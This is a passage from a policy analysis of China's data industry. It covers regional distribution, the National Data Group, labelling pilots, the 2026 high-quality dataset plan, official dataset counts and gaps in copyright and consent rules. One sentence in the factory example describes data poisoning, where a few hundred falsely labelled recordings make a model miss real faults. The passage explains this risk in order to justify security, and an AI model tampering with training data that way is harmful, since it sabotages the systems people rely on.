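All of these zones except Sichuan are in eastern China, where most of the data industry already is. The east accounted for 5.23 trillion yuan of the 2025 total, or 77 percent, according to *中國數據產業規模超6萬億元* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. The Guiding Opinions identify an opportunity for other regions, but the industry is not yet evenly spread. Guizhou, in the southwest, has more than 60,000 data-related enterprises, about one in eight of the national total if the counts use the same definition. Yet all the regions outside the east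 together produced only 1.55 trillion yuan.

The central government has recently begun to work with local governments through a company it owns, the National Data Group. The State Council's supervisor of state-owned firms announced the group's creation on 20 October 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国务院国资委宣布：国家数据集团成立* (2026). The group's main business is developing data resources, and it is based in Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei. In November it started its first joint pilots, with Hebei and the western region of Ningxia, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *国家数据集团开展首轮央地合作试点* (2026). The Ningxia pilot includes linking computing centres and helping local AI firms. In Hebei, the group is to attract other data companies to the area around its headquarters.

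### Do local plans copy one another?

Wang and colleagues argue that most local governments have carried over their old approach to big data and rushed to establish themselves early, so local data industries look much alike and lack distinct strengths. Their paper offers local governments a framework for doing better, but they work for China Electronics Digital Innovation, a data company that might hope to sell such advice. They also do not measure how similar the local plans are.

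The Guiding Opinions tell officials to guide regions towards complementary industries with their own character, and suggest four possible directions: gathering data, technical innovation, applications and computing power. The Xiamen Municipal Government repeats all four in the same order and asks its districts, in almost the same words, to become complementary and distinctive, but it does not say which district should do what.

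Other local plans are also broad. The Fujian Development and Reform Commission lists sixteen fields for showcase uses of AI, from forestry to finance. Beijing's Xicheng district, in a note on its draft data industry measures (2025), promises to stress local strengths but names nine priority fields, including finance, energy, tourism and health. Competition for national and provincial titles probably encourages this breadth, since local governments that want a title have reason to match the language of the body awarding it.

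Still, Wang and colleagues themselves describe cities that have taken different approaches. Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi, has attracted 67 data labelling companies, and the output of its labelling businesses has passed 790 million yuan. Hefei instead invites companies to test products in the city's own operations, and Hainan processes data from abroad. The criticism seems to apply more to the written plans than to what the more advanced cities are doing.

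The finding that two-thirds of data enterprises have little registered capital originally comes from an article that Wu Di and Hong Guang published in September 2024, before the Guiding Opinions came out, so it cannot reflect the policy's effects. Registered capital is also only the amount shareholders have committed to a company, and a firm with little of it may have large sales. More recent figures do not show that the typical firm is growing. The number of data enterprises rose by 17.9 percent in 2025, faster than the industry's output, so average output per firm fell by about 2 percent, to roughly 14 million yuan.

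## What do the Guiding Opinions do for AI model development?

The Guiding Opinions help AI developers mainly by encouraging companies to prepare training data. They do this in a few short passages, without setting a target for datasets or setting aside money for AI. Most of the substantive measures are in two other policies, the labelling opinions of December 2024 and a 2026 plan for industry datasets.

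### From raw records to a model

The Guiding Opinions discuss AI in the parts on technology, data use and security, and in the annex.

| What the text supports | How it could help a model |
|---|---|
| Research on labelling and synthetic data | Better or cheaper training examples |
| High-quality datasets for AI applications and key industries | Material for training and testing |
| "Data as a service", "knowledge as a service" and "model as a service" | Ways to sell access to data or to a finished model |
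| AI tools for processing and labelling data | Less manual work |
| Machine learning, large pre-trained models and "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate text, images, sound or video | Better models |
| Vector databases and analysis of several kinds of data together | Faster retrieval of relevant material |
| New applications of large models | More demand for models and data |
| Security services for AI data | Protection against leaks and tampering |

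Suppose a factory has thousands of hours of sound recordings and wants a model that can detect from sound when a machine is about to fail. Technicians first delete the damaged files and match the rest to the maintenance log. Engineers then label the sounds that came before a breakdown, and a colleague checks a sample of the labels. The developer trains the model on most of the recordings and keeps the others for testing, because a model can do well on recordings it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

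Breakdowns are rare, so the factory may have few recordings of failing machines. A simulator could help by generating synthetic data, such as the sound of a worn bearing at many speeds. Any errors in the simulator would carry over into the model, so the developer would still need real recordings for testing. The AI labelling tools mentioned in the annex would save time earlier on by proposing labels for the engineers to correct.

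The text does not define the three "as a service" terms. A natural reading is that the factory could sell access to its recordings (data), a searchable guide to faults based on them (knowledge), or a diagnosis of any recording a customer sends in (model). Security matters at every stage because anyone who can change the training data can change the model. In an attack known as data poisoning, a few hundred recordings with false labels could cause the model to miss a real fault.

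The factory would probably start with a large model pre-trained on a huge and varied dataset, as developers usually do, then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialised one. CAICT likewise sorts high-quality datasets into those for pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The Guiding Opinions mention pre-trained models only once, in a list, while their passages on datasets are about industries and applications. The document therefore seems more useful for adapting models to factories and hospitals than for building the most capable general models.

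### Labelling as skilled work

The National Development and Reform Commission, the NDA, the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security signed the labelling opinions two days before the Guiding Opinions. The labelling opinions set a target for the labelling industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year on average through 2027, which is higher than the target for the data industry as a whole. Neither document gives a base value for its target.

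Much data labelling has been routine, badly paid work that almost anyone can do, such as drawing boxes around cars in street photographs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the opinions, concluded that the Chinese government now envisions a high-tech labelling industry staffed by highly educated people. The likely reason is that developing models now takes more expert work, such as having a doctor judge whether a model has read a scan correctly.

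The opinions call for research on several labelling techniques, including matching the meaning of text, images and sound, and tools with which experts can label chains of reasoning. CSET's comment that the opinions name no specific labelling techniques to prioritise therefore seems too harsh, though they do not rank the techniques or set a budget for any of them.

The opinions are also meant to create demand for data labelling. They would add labelling services to the categories of government procurement and have officials draw up a directory of public data to label. Government departments are to work with companies on the labelling and training needed for government AI models. Workers are to get national occupational standards and skill certificates. One line calls for more capacity in AI alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) but gives no detail.

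Seven cities are running labelling pilots: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By the end of 2025, they had labelled more than 85 petabytes (85 million gigabytes) of data and supported the development of 260 models, according to 高 (2025) in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. Six months later, the volume had passed 119 petabytes and the cities had 140,000 labelling workers, according to 吴 and 刘 (2026) in *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个*.

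Among these figures, the count of 260 models is the closest to evidence of use. However, the report does not name the models or explain what serving them involved, which could range from supplying a full training set to labelling a small test.

The figures also don't separate expert labelling from routine work, so they cannot show how far the industry has changed. At a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, the National Data Administration still described labelling as moving from simple tags to "process labelling", which presumably means recording the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself.

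### The plan for industry datasets

The National Data Administration (NDA) published a draft of its dataset plan in April 2026 and gave the public a week to comment. CSET translated the draft as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The final version is dated 3 June and came out on 8 June. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) calls the plan China's first national blueprint for AI-focused data development.

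The plan consists of six "actions":

| Action | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Expand supply | Build datasets in 19 sectors and five newer fields, with leading firms bringing in their suppliers and customers |
| Improve labelling | Combine human and model labelling, certify experts and add pilot zones |
| Raise quality | Write national standards and have one quality test accepted nationwide |
| Put datasets to use | Match datasets to real tasks and return data from those tasks to the models |
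| Manage datasets | Run a national catalogue, refine the rules on training data and study ethical norms |
| Earn money from datasets | Sell through exchanges and subscriptions, try pricing by the token and experiment with datasets as loan security |

The fourth action is meant to create what the NDA calls a "data flywheel". In the factory example, the finished model would flag suspicious sounds, engineers would confirm or reject each warning, and their decisions would become labels for training the next version.

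The NDA wants "a number of" datasets that have proved useful in real applications by the end of 2028. Like most goals in the Guiding Opinions, this one does not include a figure.

Getting companies to build good datasets may depend most on the sixth action. Lu Chuncong, who heads the China Academy of Industrial Internet, found that gathering, cleaning, labelling and managing data took up most of the investment in many factory upgrades, according to 证券时报's *国家数据局出手 六大行动给AI装上“优质数据引擎”*. CAICT says the benefits are hard to see and slow to arrive. A company has little reason to do this work for others unless they pay for it. The plan therefore calls for government departments, state-owned firms and AI model companies to set an example by budgeting for data purchases, which suggests that paying for data is not yet normal.

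#### Data for robots

In its introduction to the draft, CSET describes data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, particularly for systems that interact with the physical world. The NDA itself uses milder wording, citing the difficulty of building datasets for rare situations and the high cost of collecting data in real settings.

Data for training robots is scarce. Developers of language models could start with the text on the internet, but there is no comparable archive of robots handling objects. Somebody has to record each movement, usually with a robot or a person wearing a camera. The National Data Administration wants more recordings from real machines, along with simulated and synthetic data to supplement them.

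There seems to be demand for datasets, at least in Beijing. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology begins its list of wanted datasets with those for robots and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change. The first entry is first-person video of hands handling objects, for use in settings such as assembly lines, warehouses and homes. Such video is presumably cheaper to collect than recordings from robots, though developers have to translate the human movements into robot ones.

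#### What changed after the draft

The final plan adds social credit to the list of sectors. The social credit system collects official records on whether companies and people meet their legal obligations. Hoffman (2026) argues in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* that the datasets will make this system and the police more effective, because government bodies will share more data with one another. Public security was already on the draft's list, so the concern about the police applies to both versions.

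The NDA also added a mechanism for moving datasets across borders and called for government procurement and tenders to include dataset standards. The procurement change could matter a good deal, since suppliers would then have to meet the standards to win government contracts.

The draft sensibly warned regions not to rush into labelling zones or build low-quality copies of one another's projects. The final text omits this warning but still invites more regions to set up zones in an "orderly" way.

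### What do the dataset counts show?

Official counts of high-quality datasets have risen very quickly:

| Date | Datasets | Volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 | 11 |
| End of 2025 | over 100,000 | over 890 | 9 |
| June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | over 126,000 | over 1,815 | 14 |

The first row comes from NDA guidelines that Hoffman quotes, the second from 高, the third from 吴 and 刘, and the last from Xinhua.

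The number of datasets nearly tripled in the second half of 2025, an increase of 65,000. Some of the increase came from 140 dataset-building tasks that the NDA and 26 ministries had assigned to 72 leading organisations. But those tasks can hardly account for all of it, and officials may also have counted collections that already existed.

The pattern changed between the end of 2025 and August 2026, when the number of datasets grew by only about a quarter while their volume doubled. The datasets added in 2026 must have been much larger than the earlier ones, or the existing ones must have grown. More video and sensor data could explain this and would fit the emphasis on robots, but the announcements do not break down the totals by type.

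As with Jiangsu's thresholds for data firms, volume is a poor measure of value. A large language model is trained on tens of trillions of tokens of text, which take up perhaps a few hundred terabytes. One petabyte of good text would be more than enough, so most of the 1,815 petabytes must be something other than good text.

The dataset counts in the announcements of December 2025 and July and August 2026 measure supply rather than usefulness. A developer could test whether a dataset is useful by training the same model with and without it and comparing the test results, but the announcements include no such comparisons. They also do not report how many of the datasets developers have used, or which developers used them.

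The official definition requires a high-quality dataset to improve a model's performance, but it is doubtful that every dataset in the count has passed a test of this. The National Data Administration was still working on a common testing method in June 2026, and it aims to have datasets proven in use by the end of 2028.

A national platform for managing datasets, which began a trial on 29 April 2026, could eventually provide better evidence. According to Hoffman, suppliers can use it to publish datasets and have their quality evaluated, users can search for data, and officials can monitor dataset construction. If the NDA published download or purchase figures, outsiders could at least tell which datasets attract interest.

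The National Data Administration has moved its emphasis away from data volume. At the Xiamen meeting, it said that model companies used to ask whether there was any data, and now ask whether there is enough of the right data and whether it is good.

### A state company for data

China National Data Group, the central state company that began joint pilots with Hebei and Ningxia in November 2026, may become an important supplier of data for AI. When it opened in October, it promised the AI industry high-quality datasets and corpora (large collections of language data), according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026).

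China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) lists the group's founders and funders as the State Council, the Xiong'an administration, China's three big telecoms companies and its two main power grid companies. The group's general manager is Chen Ronghui, a former deputy director of the NDA.

The telecoms and grid companies hold extensive data on communications and electricity use, some of it personal. Access to even part of this would give the group an advantage over private data firms, which the Guiding Opinions are supposed to help grow. But Xinhua lists no datasets, prices or delivery dates, so for now the group has only made a promise to AI developers.

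### What the text leaves out

The Guiding Opinions contain no rules on whether developers may train AI models on copyrighted works, whether people must consent to the use of their personal data for training, or what content a training set may include. They support the use of personal data provided that personal information rights are protected, and call for stronger protection of private data and trade secrets. These principles are too general for a developer to determine whether a particular collection of photographs or messages is lawful to train on.

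Other Chinese rules partly cover these questions. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. The Measures require providers to train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information unless the law provides another basis. Providers must also guard against discrimination when they choose training data. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they would not cover the factory's model if only its own engineers used it. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 would still apply to any personal data in the recordings, and the Cyberspace Administration coordinates its enforcement. The Copyright Law has no specific exception for AI training. Copyright holders can sue, and the copyright authorities can act against some infringements.

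In its April draft, the National Data Administration (NDA) proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", which would have let developers use more works without permission or payment. It also proposed to explore flexible regulation of the training stage. The final plan contains neither proposal. Instead, the NDA promises to refine the rules on training data, promote the "orderly" use of copyrighted works, and improve licensing and revenue sharing.

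Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in AI. The new wording is friendlier to publishers and artists, since licences and shared revenue imply that developers will pay. But it does not settle whether developers need permission, and the NDA has no authority to change copyright law by itself.

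The main addition on content since the Guiding Opinions is a technical standard for judging dataset quality, which a national standards committee for data published in August 2025. It says that training data should not contain discriminatory content, material that infringes other people's rights or anything that violates "socialist core values". Hoffman sees this as political control built into the definition of quality. A collection of accurate news reports could therefore fail the quality test because of its politics. The requirement would gain force if government buyers adopted the dataset standards in their tenders, as the June plan proposes.
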